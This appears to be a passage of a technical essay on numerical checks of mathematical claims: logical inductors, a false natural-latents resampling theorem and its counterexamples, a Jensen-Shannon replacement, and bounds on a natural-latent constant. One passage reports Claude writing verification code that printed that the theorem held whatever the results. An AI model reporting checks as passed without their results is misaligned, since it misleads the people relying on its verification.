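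The search always succeeds. The orders are continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices at which the combined trader buys only what costs $1 and sells only what costs nothing. It can't profit from such trades. Those prices may not be fractions, but fractions close enough to them meet the day's tolerance.

The tolerances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the combined trader's total gain always stays below $1. After weighting, the losses of all the copies add up to at most $2. If one copy's profits grew without limit, its share of the combined profits would eventually outweigh the others' losses and push the total above $1. This is impossible, so no trader exploits these prices.

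An open-source Python implementation, written to explain the theory to software engineers, follows the same steps, except that the user supplies the traders because going through every possible program would make any test impractical. The code enumerates sets of fractional prices and, for each set, calculates the combined trader's maximum gain under any assignment of true and false.

One of its examples has a single trader and a single sentence, "Socrates is a man". At price p, the trader orders 8 − 10p shares, capped at one share bought or sold. With a tolerance of 0.01, the search returns a price of exactly 4/5, at which the order is zero. Any price between about 0.795 and 0.801 would also have met the tolerance.

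In another example, the program learns three facts in turn: if Socrates is a man then he is mortal, Socrates is mortal, and Socrates is a man. It gives the first a price of 0 after the first update and 1 after the second and third. The price of "Socrates is a man" stays at 0 even after the program has learned that it's true.

This doesn't violate the criterion, although it looks like a bug. The example's traders deal only in the first sentence, so none of them profits from the wrong price for "Socrates is a man". The initial price of 0 for a sentence already known to be true is also allowed. Under Garrabrant and colleagues' weights, the copies of the first trader have a total weight of one half. If that trader buys a whole share at a price of 0, the combined trader gains 50 cents, exactly the first day's tolerance.

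The implementation can't run for long. The number of price sets to try grows exponentially with the number of sentences and with the number of days, because the tolerance halves each day. Each extra sentence also doubles the number of truth assignments to check for every price set, and the budget step makes the traders' formulas exponentially longer. On day 10 with ten sentences, a plain grid with spacing equal to that day's tolerance has about 10³⁰ price sets, each with 1,024 truth assignments to check.

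### Why no finite run settles it

Even a faster computer couldn't test the criterion itself, because it could still check only finitely many days of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after its prices are changed on finitely many days. Their example is to "completely ruin its beliefs on the 23rd day" by setting every price to zero. A trader could then buy a million shares of "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing and make a million dollars, but only once, so its profit would still have an upper limit.

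The general result follows from the definition, at least when each day's prices form a finite list, as they do in the algorithm. If a trader exploits the altered prices, a second trader can place the same orders on the unaltered days and none on the others. When an order depends on an altered price, the second trader looks up that price in a finite stored table. The two traders' net worths can then differ only by the value of the orders on the altered days, which is a fixed amount. The second trader's net worth against the original prices therefore also has a lower limit and no upper limit, so the original prices weren't a logical inductor either.

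A finite record of prices, sensible or absurd, therefore can't settle whether the whole sequence is a logical inductor. If the record is followed by the algorithm's prices for all later days, the sequence is a logical inductor. If "1 + 1 = 2" is priced at 50 cents on every later day, a trader can exploit the sequence, so it is not a logical inductor.

The theorems about how logical inductors behave are hard to test for the same reason. One of them implies that if late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents. A price of 60 cents on day 1000 wouldn't contradict this.

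A tester also cannot work out in general how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays within a chosen distance of $1. With such a function, one could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while watching for a price that is still too low after the day the function gives. One of the two would always turn up, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to less than $1. But no algorithm can decide provability for every sentence.

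### What a run can test

A finite run can test some guarantees that come with the algorithm but not with the criterion. Finding a day's prices may take a very long search, but checking them takes only one pass through the truth assignments for the sentences involved. A tester can also confirm that no copy has lost more than its budget and that the combined trader's total gain is below $1.

These tests catch bugs. Suppose a bug fixes the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, the theorem is on the list from day 1, and the only trader buys one share a day. The combined trader buys half a share each day and gains 25 cents on it. This is within the tolerance on days 1 and 2, but the tolerance on day 3 is 12.5 cents, so the check fails. The failure shows that the code doesn't implement the algorithm, but the prices could still satisfy the criterion, since the bug might disappear on day 4.

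The proof also implies a limit on what each trader can gain. The combined trader gains less than $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so any one copy's weighted gain is below $3. Before weighting, trader k with a budget of b dollars therefore gains less than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. For the first trader with a budget of $1, the limit is $12, which a short run could test. For the tenth trader with a budget of $10, it is about $3.1 million, which is too high to expose a bug in any run the implementation could finish.

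## How did a false theorem about shared abstractions pass its numerical test?

A numerical check is most convincing when a proof agrees with it. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a false theorem with both a three-step proof and a numerical search whose worst case fell just inside the claimed bound.

### Natural latents

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observed variables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever his is. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if hers is a natural latent, meaning that it satisfies two conditions. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given the latent. Redundancy requires that you can determine the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

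One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples is a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from either of two chunks of the gas that are some distance apart, and once you know it, you can learn nothing more about the molecules in one chunk by examining the other. Temperature is therefore a natural latent over the chunks. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to follow from Bob's only if hers is natural, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's must follow from each of them. They hope to use conditions like these to work out which human concepts an AI's model must also contain in some form.

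The conditions rarely hold exactly, so each has an error, which is a KL divergence. The theorem that failed uses a looser form of redundancy than the one above. The latent may contain randomness of its own, but X₁ must tell you as much about it as X₁ and X₂ together, and so must X₂. The error for X₁ is

e₁ = D( P[X₁, X₂, Λ] ‖ P[X₁, X₂] P[Λ|X₁] )

The error e₁ is the average amount of information that X₂ adds about Λ when you already know X₁. The error e₂ is defined the same way, with X₁ and X₂ swapped. In the earlier example of two observers who each report a hidden coin with a 10% chance of error, e₁ and e₂ are both 0.146 nats, and the mediation error is zero.

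Resampling replaces Λ with a new variable, Λ′, drawn from Λ's distribution given X₂ alone. X₁ then gives no information about Λ′ beyond what X₂ gives, so e₂ becomes exactly zero. Intuitively, e₁ should stay small too, because if X₁ and X₂ give nearly the same information about Λ, Λ′ should closely resemble Λ. The theorem in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* made this precise by claiming that if e₁ and e₂ are both at most ε, then after resampling e₁ is at most 9ε.

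For the two observers, resampling means taking the second report and flipping it 10% of the time. This raises e₁ from 0.146 to 0.231 nats, a factor of 1.58, so the theorem holds by a wide margin in this example.

### Three steps to a factor of nine

The proof starts by shrinking the errors. It defines a new latent, Γ, that equals Λ with probability p and otherwise takes a fixed value that carries no information. Every error then shrinks by exactly the factor p. With p = 0.01, the observers' errors of 0.146 and 0.231 become 0.00146 and 0.00231, and their ratio is still 1.58. So if any latent broke the bound, others would break it with arbitrarily small errors, and proving the bound for very small errors is enough. Gillen was "kinda suspicious" of this part, commenting on the post that it "feels like magic". Wentworth replied that it did seem a powerful technique.

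The next step replaces KL divergence with the squared Hellinger distance, which is easier to handle:

D(P‖Q) ≈ 2 Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

For a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time, both sides come to 0.000200. The sum on the right is the ordinary squared distance between two points whose coordinates are the square roots of the probabilities. Unlike KL divergence, the distance itself obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B.

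Because e₂ is at most ε, the average distance from P[Λ|X₂] to P[Λ|X₁, X₂] is at most √(ε/2). The same bound holds between P[Λ|X₁, X₂] and P[Λ|X₁], because of e₁. It also holds between P[Λ|X₁] and P[Λ′|X₁], because averaging over X₂ can't increase a squared Hellinger distance. By the triangle inequality, the average distance from P[Λ|X₂] to P[Λ′|X₁] is at most 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of that bound is 9ε.

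### The optimiser's answer

Wentworth and Lorell also used an optimiser to search over joint distributions for the largest error after resampling at each fixed total e₁ + e₂, and they plotted that error against the total. At the steepest part of the curve, they read off an error of about 0.02 for a total of 0.005, a ratio of 4. Since the total is at most 2ε, this suggested a true factor of about 8, just under the 9 in their proof.

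They thought the best factor might be lower still. In the worst cases the optimiser found, one of the two original errors was 5 to 10 times the other, so dividing by the larger error alone gives a factor between 4.4 and 4.8. Removing one step from the path would reduce the proved bound from 9ε to 4ε, but they left that for later. They attributed the noise in the plot to the optimiser occasionally failing to find the maximum.

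The comparison also contained a slip. The post gives 9/2 as the proved limit on the plotted ratio, which is right when the two errors are equal. But if one error is zero, a bound of 9ε allows a ratio of up to 9.

The error size they tested matters more. The first step of the proof is correct, and it implies that a ratio reached at one error size can also be reached at every smaller size. The largest possible ratio can therefore only stay level or rise as the error shrinks. A ratio of 4 at a total error of 0.005 is only a lower limit on the worst case, and the largest ratio at 0.000005 could be much higher.

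### What scaling leaves unchanged

In October 2025, Gillen and Harwood posted the flaw as a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The Hellinger approximation comes from a Taylor series. Each outcome contributes

P × ( 2t + t² + ⅔t³ + … ), where t = 1 − √(Q/P)

and the approximation drops everything from t³ on. That is safe if t is small. But scaling the errors down multiplies P and Q by the same factor for nearly every outcome. It brings √P and √Q close together while leaving Q/P, and so t, exactly as it was.

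Gillen and Harwood illustrated this with two distributions over two outcomes. P gives the first outcome probability zp, Q gives it zq, and z shrinks towards zero. With p = 1 and q = 0.01, t is 0.9 at every z. The t² term is 0.81z and the t³ term is 0.486z, so the term the proof drops is always 60% of the one before it.

| z | D(P‖Q) | 2 × squared Hellinger distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.367 | 0.167 | 2.19 |
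| 0.001 | 0.00362 | 0.00162 | 2.23 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00000362 | 0.00000162 | 2.23 |

Both columns go to zero, but their ratio doesn't approach 1, and making Q smaller moves it further from 1. With q = 10⁻⁶ the ratio settles at 6.4, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of p/q, while the squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2.

Wentworth and Lorell at first objected that the factor P in front drives the whole series to zero, so the third-order term does vanish in the end. But it vanishes only as fast as the second-order term, when it is supposed to be negligible by comparison. After working through the code and the mathematics, they agreed that the approximation needs Q/P to be close to 1 and that their scaling does not bring Q/P closer to 1.

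### A counterexample with four outcomes

Gillen and Harwood had found the flaw by way of a counterexample, a distribution for which resampling gives an error more than 10 times the larger of the original two. A simpler one has only four possible outcomes and needs no computer. Let X₁ and X₂ be switches that nearly always agree:

| X₁ | X₂ | Λ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 | 1/4 |
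| on | on | 1 | 1/4 |
| off | off | 0 | 1/2 − m |
| off | on | 0 | m |

Λ is a coin toss when both switches are on, and 0 otherwise. Once you know X₁, learning X₂ gives you no more information about Λ, so e₁ is zero. If you know only that X₂ is on, there's a small chance you are in the last row, where Λ is always 0. This makes e₂ about m ln 2, or 0.69m.

Now resample Λ from X₂. In the last row X₂ is on, so Λ′ is a coin toss there, and an event that used to be impossible, a latent of 1 with X₁ off, has probability m/2. Someone who knows only that X₁ is off expects it with probability m. Someone who also knows that X₂ is on expects it with probability of about one half. KL divergence charges ln(0.5/m) for that gap, which grows without limit as m shrinks. Adding up all the outcomes, the new e₁ is about m × (½ ln(1/m) − 0.19). Divided by e₂, it gives these ratios:

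| m | New e₁ divided by old e₂ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.0 |
| 0.0001 | 6.4 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9.7 |
| 10⁻¹² | 19.7 |
| 10⁻⁹⁰ | 149 |

The theorem holds on this family until m drops to about 1 in 386,000. At a total error of 0.005 nats, the value that Wentworth and Lorell read off their plot, the ratio is 3.3, close to the 4 that their optimiser found. To see a ratio above 9 on this family, they would have had to follow the curve down to total errors below 0.000002 nats.

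The theorem assumes that all eight combinations of X₁, X₂ and Λ have positive probability, but four of them have zero probability in this example. Giving each of those four a probability of 10⁻²⁰ satisfies the assumption and barely changes the ratio at m = 10⁻⁶. The proof fails only when it converts back to KL divergence. The geometry in its last step also holds in this example, where twice the squared Hellinger distance goes from 1.17m to 2.17m, a factor of 1.85 for any small m.

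Could a factor larger than 9 have saved the theorem? Wentworth and Lorell settled that by changing the numbers in Gillen and Harwood's code. Their version gives three of the eight combinations probabilities of about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The others get b = 10⁻⁹⁰, c = 10⁻⁹¹ three times over, and r × b, with r set to 20 million. They then computed the limit as c goes to zero with b fixed at 10c. The new error approaches

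5(r + 1)/11

times the sum of the original two. Since r can be as large as you like, no constant works.

However, the limit is a misleading guide to the ratio's size. For r = 20 million, the limit is about 9 million, but the ratio is only about 137 at b = 10⁻⁹⁰. To reach half the limit, c would need more than five million zeros after the decimal point. Violations of this theorem grow with the logarithm of the improbability, which is one reason they are easy to overlook.

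The result still fails if mediation is also required. Wentworth and Lorell had noted in their post that when they added the mediation error to the total, the optimiser's factor was roughly 1. A distribution with three outcomes gives a factor of about 2. Let X₁ and X₂ both be 0 with probability 0.99. Otherwise, X₂ is 1 and X₁ is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If Λ is a copy of X₁, mediation is perfect and e₁ is zero, while e₂ is 0.0069 nats. Resampling from X₂ gives an error of 0.0140. The ratio again grows without limit as X₂ = 1 becomes rarer. Gillen and Harwood had an example with a ratio of 3.39 to the sum of all three errors, and soon afterwards one in which the ratio goes to infinity.

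### Why nobody believed the numbers

Wentworth and Lorell had already seen violations much like Gillen and Harwood's in their own runs, with nearly all the probability on one outcome, but had attributed them to numerical error.

One of the finders had the same reaction and spent a full day looking for the supposed bug in the numerical code, which used the Python library numpy. By then the pair had gone through the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. They were computing examples only to gather evidence for a tighter bound before trying to prove one. Gillen and Harwood report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they spent about 20 hours on the proof before finding the flaw, then several days verifying it. The proof had made the counterexample harder to believe, so the numerical check was no longer fully independent of the proof.

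It was reasonable in itself to suspect the arithmetic. Ordinary floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so if m is 10⁻¹⁷ in the example with the switches, the computer stores 1/2 − m as exactly 1/2. If the program calculates e₂ by subtracting one entropy near 0.35 from another, it rounds each entropy by up to 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The true value of e₂ is only 7 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the program may return zero, a negative number or a number several times too large. Any ratio with that number as its denominator is meaningless.

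At m = 10⁻⁶, double precision still computes e₂ correctly to about nine digits, and the ratio is already 9.7. So one way to tell a real violation from a rounding error is to increase the tiny probabilities gradually and see whether the violation fades smoothly or disappears suddenly.

Gillen and Harwood kept the tiny probabilities and recomputed with more digits in sympy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics that allows any number of digits, and the violation was still there. Wentworth and Lorell, who hadn't increased the precision for their own cases, congratulated them on doing so.

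Sympy then also proved unreliable. Under some rare conditions it dropped precision without warning, and a couple of times this caused sizeable errors in the KL divergences. Gillen and Harwood knew of no sure way to avoid the bug and switched to Mathematica. The formula for the limit is less vulnerable to such errors because it comes from algebra and anyone can rederive it by hand.

Once convinced, Wentworth and Lorell put the chance that the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory at more than 80%.

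### Rare events and KL divergence

The failed theorem's assumptions average over the original distribution, but its conclusion averages over the resampled one. A reader of the later replacement theorem suggested that this mismatch caused the failure, and the example with the switches supports this. Under the original distribution, Λ is never 1 when X₁ is off, so e₁ and e₂ put no weight on that event. Resampling makes the event possible, and it then adds a lot to the new error.

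A similar inequality holds if every average uses the original distribution. Let R be the distribution that keeps X₁ and X₂ as they are and draws the latent from P[Λ′|X₁]. Wentworth and Lorell proved, after some exchanges with a language model, that D(P‖R) is at most e₁ + e₂. For the switches, D(P‖R) is 0.5m and e₁ + e₂ is 0.69m. They had hoped for a much more general inequality covering arbitrary conditions of this kind, but Lorell refuted it numerically before they had proved any version.

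Improbable events had caused trouble for natural latents before. The translation guarantee assumes that Alice and Bob make identical predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, posted in June 2024, considers predictions that are close in KL divergence but not identical. For example, Alice and Bob might both be predicting the output of a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is nearly certain that the output is a copy of the input, and Bob is nearly certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about 1 in 10¹⁵.

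Alice and Bob would each need about 50 bits of evidence to adopt the other's view, so the KL divergence is about 50 bits in each direction. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he has nothing to explain. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit. With a longer channel and a suitable mixing probability, the difference between the latents can exceed any fixed multiple of the divergence.

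KL divergence is too small in the channel counterexample, because giving the other view a probability of just 2⁻⁵⁰ limits the penalty for being wrong to 50 bits. It is too large in the switches counterexample, because the penalty keeps growing for an event that hardly ever happens. Three binary variables are enough to find the switches counterexample, provided that one probability is very small. The channel has to be large, because with a three-bit channel the latents differ by 3 bits and the smaller of the two divergences is also about 3 bits, so nothing looks wrong.

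The 2024 post already discussed replacing KL divergence, but favored keeping it because it fits well with information theory and thermodynamics. It suggested resampling as a partial remedy. Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits, but what each value of the latent implies about the channel differs by only about 100 bits on average. One reader saw no problem to fix and pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly overturn a whole theory of the brain, so perhaps a few bits of evidence should sometimes change an agent's concepts completely.

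### The Jensen–Shannon replacement

Two weeks after learning of the flaw, Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

No outcome is more than twice as likely under P or Q as under M, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however improbable the outcomes. For Alice's and Bob's channel it is almost exactly that maximum, so the two no longer count as having similar predictions. The square root of the divergence also obeys the triangle inequality, so the path argument from the failed proof works for errors of any size, without scaling or approximation.

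Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ now be the Jensen–Shannon errors for redundancy in X₁, redundancy in X₂ and mediation. After resampling from X₂,

- the new e₂ is zero,
- the new e₁ is at most (2√e₂ + √e₁)²,
- the new e₃ is at most (2√e₂ + √e₃)².

If all the original errors equal ε, both bounds equal 9ε, the same factor as in the false theorem, because the path again has three legs. Lorell also gives a simpler bound: every new error is at most 5(e₁ + e₂ + e₃). This bound is trivial once the original errors add up to more than 0.139 nats, because it then exceeds the largest value the divergence can take.

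The switches pass easily. Their original e₂ is 0.216m, the new e₁ is 0.389m and the bound is 0.863m. These proportions hold for any small m, including 10⁻⁹⁰. The drawback is that the replacement changes what "approximately" means throughout the theory. Lorell found the Jensen–Shannon divergence somewhat ad hoc compared with KL divergence and wasn't sure whether everything else should use it too.

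The new bound passed both the random sampling and a gradient ascent that Lorell ran to try to break it. The reader who had a language model search for counterexamples used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and posted the transcript, which shows ways such a check can pass by accident. Claude's first program tried four distributions and then printed that all of them verified the theorem, a message it would have printed whatever the results.

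The next program used gradient descent. In its runs against the main bound, it printed only "NaN", the code for an undefined number, after the starting value, then crashed. Claude's repairs included raising any probability below 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰. Both versions reported a counterexample only if the new error exceeded its bound by more than 10⁻⁶.

If someone had applied that threshold to the false KL theorem, using the switches, the program would have reported no counterexample at any m, even though the ratio of the new error to the old one has no upper limit. The new error there exceeds nine times the old one by at most about 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats, when m is close to one in a million. Searching for the largest ratio instead of the largest difference avoids this problem.

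As a control, the reader gave Claude the false theorem twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one in case the first had biased it. Both times Claude claimed to have found counterexamples, which is mildly reassuring about its ability to write such searches. But the false theorem has a different divergence and a different bound, so the control tested different code, and the search code for the Jensen–Shannon theorem was never tested on a false claim.

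## Did small cases predict the right constant for natural latents?

The larger claim of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* is that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does a nearly as good one of the stricter, deterministic kind. Without the resampling theorem, this claim was a conjecture again. For the next ten months, the main evidence about whether it was true, and about how much worse the deterministic latent could be, came from small cases.

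Call the observed variables X and Y. Both kinds of latent have the same mediation error, I(X;Y|Λ), which is the mutual information left between X and Y once you know Λ. They differ in how they measure redundancy:

stochastic total = I(X;Y|Λ) + I(Λ;Y|X) + I(Λ;X|Y)

deterministic total = I(X;Y|Λ) + H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y)

The stochastic redundancy errors are the ones used in the resampling theorem. The deterministic errors include all the uncertainty about Λ that remains when you know only one variable, even randomness that neither variable could remove. A latent's deterministic total is therefore at least as large as its stochastic total.

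For example, let X and Y be two long runs of flips of the same biased coin. The exact bias explains all the agreement between the runs, but you can't determine its tenth decimal place from either run. Rounding the bias removes the digits you can't determine, but leaves some of the agreement unexplained. Under the conjecture, some compromise always works fairly well, because the best deterministic total is at most C times the best stochastic total, where C is the same constant for every pair of variables.

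This is easy to prove if the stochastic total can be exactly zero. The values of X and Y then fall into matching blocks, with X and Y independent inside each block. The block's label is a perfect deterministic latent, and any other perfect latent is that label with some noise added.

The approximate version matters because Wentworth and Lorell's translation guarantee uses deterministic latents, but stochastic latents are easier to find in data, where you can look for three variables each of which makes the other two independent. They offered $500 for a proof in April 2025 and said that a factor of 2 or 3 would be fine.

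### Two binary variables

Some deterministic latents are available for every distribution. A constant latent always takes the same value, so its redundancy errors are zero and its mediation error is I(X;Y). A latent that copies X explains all the agreement and is certain given X, so its only error is H(X|Y). A copy of Y has an error of H(Y|X). The best deterministic total is therefore at most

min[ I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X) ]

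Suppose X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of it that is wrong with probability q. At q = 0.1, a constant latent has an error of 0.531 bits, and a latent that copies X or Y has an error of 0.469 bits. As q increases, the constant's error falls and the copy's error rises, until both are 0.5 bits at q = 0.11.

A stochastic latent can do better. In the numerical searches that Gillen and Harwood published in January 2026, the best one was a biased coin toss that favours the shared value when X and Y agree, and a fair toss when they disagree. If a is the probability that it matches the shared value, its total error is

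4h(u) − h(q) − 3(1 − q)h(a) − 3q, where u = (1 − q)a + q/2

and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. At q = 0.11 the best choice is a = 0.949. The mediation error is then 0.072 bits and each redundancy error is 0.102 bits, for a total of 0.275. The ratio of the deterministic total to the stochastic one is 0.5/0.275, or about 1.82. Gillen and Harwood computed the peak as 1.81792.

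When q is 0.25 or higher, the best choice is a = 0.5, which makes the latent independent of X and Y. The latent then does no better than a constant latent, so the ratio is 1. So when X and Y are binary and each is 0 half the time, the stochastic latent has an advantage only in a fairly narrow range of noise levels.

Gillen and Harwood showed that their latent is a local minimum, so no small adjustment improves it. They thought it was also the global minimum but had not proved this. Uneven marginals changed the curves but did not produce a worse ratio.

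They then tried distributions in which X and Y have three values each. An outer program searched for the worst distribution, and for each candidate an inner program searched for its best latents. After tens of hours of searching, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79. A few were higher, but those came from inner searches that had stopped at a bad local minimum.

The 1.79 is a sign that the larger search was incomplete. A two-valued variable is a three-valued variable with one value that never occurs, so the true maximum for three values must be at least 1.818, and the search missed at least the two-valued case.

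Local minima can push the ratio either way. If the program misses the best deterministic latent, the ratio comes out too high, which looks like a counterexample and prompts investigation. If it misses the best stochastic latent, the ratio comes out too low and looks like a pass. An exhaustive search can find the best deterministic latent in small cases. A deterministic latent sorts the possible outcomes into groups, and there are 15 ways to do this for two binary variables, 21,147 for two three-valued variables and about 10 billion for two four-valued ones. Stochastic latents vary continuously, so they can't all be searched this way.

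A commenter on the 2025 bounty had already raised a false alarm of the first kind. In the commenter's example, two observers report a hidden fair coin. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and with probability 0.44 they share one source of error, so they are either both right or both wrong. The commenter compared latents by the largest of their three errors, not by the total. That error is 0.091 bits for the hidden coin and 0.472 bits for a copy of one report. For every deterministic latent the commenter tried, it was more than 5 times as large as for the hidden coin.

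The commenter had left out a latent that records only whether both reports are heads. Its largest error is 0.236 bits, which brings the ratio down to 2.6. The reports disagree 10.08% of the time, so this is one of the distributions that Gillen and Harwood later studied. The hidden coin's total error is 0.271 bits, and the copy is the best deterministic latent by that measure, so the ratio is only 1.74. The choice of measure matters when comparing constants, because a factor of C for total error guarantees only a factor of 3C for the largest error.

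### Strings that share half their bits

In the graphs for even marginals, the best deterministic total matched the formula min[I(X;Y), H(X|Y), H(Y|X)] almost perfectly. The formula was slightly loose for very uneven marginals. This suggested proving the conjecture by showing that every stochastic latent has a total error of at least 1/n times this minimum. A constant or a copy would then always be within a factor of n of the best stochastic latent. For the binary family above, n = 1.82 appears to be enough.

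A reader of Gillen and Harwood's post showed that no n works in general. Let X and Y be strings of 2k random bits whose first k bits are identical and whose other bits are independent. With k = 10, knowing one string tells you 10 bits of the other and leaves 10 unknown, so all three quantities in the formula equal 10 bits.

But the shared half is a perfect latent. You can read it off either string, and once you know it the strings have nothing else in common, so its total error is zero, which is less than 10/n for any n. This case does not refute the conjecture, because the shared half is also a deterministic latent. The proposed proof fails because it considers only constants and copies of whole strings, and the right latent here is a copy of part of a string.

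The same problem can arise when X and Y take only three values each. Suppose both are 0 half the time, and otherwise each is independently 1 or 2 with equal probability. The variable that records whether X is 0 is a perfect latent. I(X;Y) is 1 bit, and H(X|Y) and H(Y|X) are both half a bit, so the formula gives 0.5, but the true answer is 0.

This can't happen with two binary variables. If they have two matching blocks, each block contains one value of X and one of Y, so the variables determine each other and a copy is already perfect. The formula therefore looked good in the binary case, the only one too small to contain the exact counterexample. The three-valued search would not have exposed the counterexample either, because it compared the best stochastic and deterministic latents with each other and didn't test the formula.

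### Two nearly identical measurements

A July 2026 post, *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, worked out the stochastic errors exactly for a case at the other extreme, in which X and Y are Gaussian variables with infinitely many possible values. It starts from an identity that holds for any latent and any distribution:

I(Λ;X|Y) + I(Λ;Y|X) = I(Λ;X,Y) − I(X;Y) + I(X;Y|Λ)

The left side is the total redundancy error. For a fixed mediation error, reducing it means finding the latent that carries the least information about X and Y together, and information theorists had already solved that problem for Gaussians. Suppose X and Y have correlation ρ, and the latent leaves as much mutual information between them as a correlation of r would. The two redundancy errors then add up to at least

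log₂( (1 + ρ)/(1 + r) )

and some latent achieves this. The post's author also ran a random search over latents, and none got below the limit.

If the latent must explain all the agreement, r is 0, and each redundancy error approaches half a bit as X and Y become nearly identical. Long runs of the biased coin give the same half bit. However long the runs are, the second doubles the data, which halves the variance of your estimate of the bias and so gives you half a bit more information about it.

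Allowing some mediation error reduces the total error. The mediation error is ½ log₂(1/(1 − r²)). When it is added to the expression above, the total is smallest at r = ½ whenever ρ is larger than ½. As ρ approaches 1, all three errors approach 0.21 bits and the total approaches 0.62 bits.

For comparison, a simple deterministic latent divides the scale of X into equal intervals and records which one X is in. Narrow intervals are hard to identify from Y, and wide ones leave much of the agreement between X and Y unexplained. When X and Y are nearly identical, the best width is about 3.6 times the standard deviation of their difference. The mediation error is then 0.53 bits and the uncertainty about the interval given Y is 0.72 bits, for a total of 1.25 bits. Using the average of X and Y in place of X gives about the same total.

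The ratio is about 2.0, noticeably worse than anything in the binary searches. This doesn't prove that C is at least 2, because some less obvious deterministic latent might do better than equal intervals, but it is a reason to distrust 1.82. A long scale needs many boundaries, while a binary variable has room for only one, and whichever deterministic latent you choose, some values on the long scale will be close to a boundary.

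The post also says that the hard part of the conjecture is distributions that almost split into separate blocks, and that Gaussian methods provably can't handle them. Neither the binary family nor the Gaussian one could show that a finite C exists for every distribution.

### The proof, and a stricter claim that fails

In August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models, Lorell published a Lean proof of the conjecture with C = 1771. It covers every pair of variables with any finite number of values. Another Lean proof, written mainly by GPT-5.6, later extended the result to more than two observed variables, with a constant that depends on the number of observed variables.

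The theorem compares total errors, so the deterministic latent may have a larger mediation error than the stochastic one if its other errors are small enough. One of the people extending the proof disliked this and wanted a stricter version, in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the stochastic one and its redundancy error is at most a constant times the stochastic latent's.

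Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample that uses only two binary variables. Let Y be a copy of a fair coin flip X that is wrong 10% of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank. Its errors are

- mediation: 0.99 × 0.531 = 0.5257 bits
- redundancy: 0.01 × 0.469 = 0.0047 bits

The constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5310 bits, just over the cap of 0.5257, so the stricter version rules it out. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits. This bound can be seen by placing the four possible outcomes at the corners of a square, so that each side joins two outcomes with the same X or the same Y. A deterministic latent gives each corner a label. If the labels at the ends of a side differ, someone who knows the shared value is still unsure of the label, which adds 0.235 bits to the total redundancy error. If the latent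 isn't constant, its label changes somewhere around the square and has to change back, so at least two sides contribute.

A copy of X achieves 0.469 bits exactly, so the ratio is 0.469/0.00469 = 100. If the latent reveals X with probability 0.001 instead, the ratio is 1,000. The ratio grows without bound as this probability approaches zero, so no constant works.

The stochastic latent's advantage comes from randomness. You can get any weighted average of two latents' errors by tossing an independent coin to decide which latent to use. *Tension Bounds for Information Complexity* (2014) studies the set of values that the three stochastic errors can take together, which it calls the tension region, and describes it as closed and convex. Deterministic latents can't be averaged in this way. Two binary variables have only 15 of them, so if a cap is just below one latent's mediation error, the nearest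 latent that meets the cap may have very different errors.

The failure depends on the cap being exact. Raising it by 0.0053 bits, or 1% of the mutual information, allows the constant latent and removes the counterexample. If the rule lets the deterministic latent have up to 1.1 times the stochastic mediation error, this family of examples can't produce a ratio above 11. None of these examples contradicts the original conjecture. The copy of X has a lower total error than the stochastic latent, 0.469 bits against 0.530.

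This counterexample needed no large variables or tiny probabilities, and people had already studied its distribution in detail. Searches for the lowest total would still have missed it, because its stochastic latent isn't good by that measure.

### From 1771 to below 7

Lorell did not expect 1771 to be anywhere near the true value. In testing, 1.838 "kept showing up everywhere", and Gillen and Harwood had found roughly the same number in later work. Lorell described the expected constant more loosely, as around 2 to 5. People then used language models to improve the bounds from both directions:

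| Successive bounds on C | Values |
|---|---|
| C is at most | 1771, 698, 517, 96, then below 7 |
| C is at least | 1.948, 1.96, then above 2 |

A lower bound on C needs only one distribution, while an upper bound has to hold for every distribution. Local minima are also less of a problem for the lower bound, because any stochastic latent gives a valid bound and a better one would only raise the ratio. The lower bound does require a guarantee that no deterministic latent does well. In the binary example, checking all 15 deterministic latents and one stochastic latent is enough to show that C is at least about 1.81.

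The bound above 2 comes from a construction with 30 points, checked by interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic replaces each rounded number with a lower and an upper limit and carries both through the calculation. If the lower limit on the ratio is still above 2 at the end, rounding error can't explain the result. This check matters because the ratio is so close to 2.

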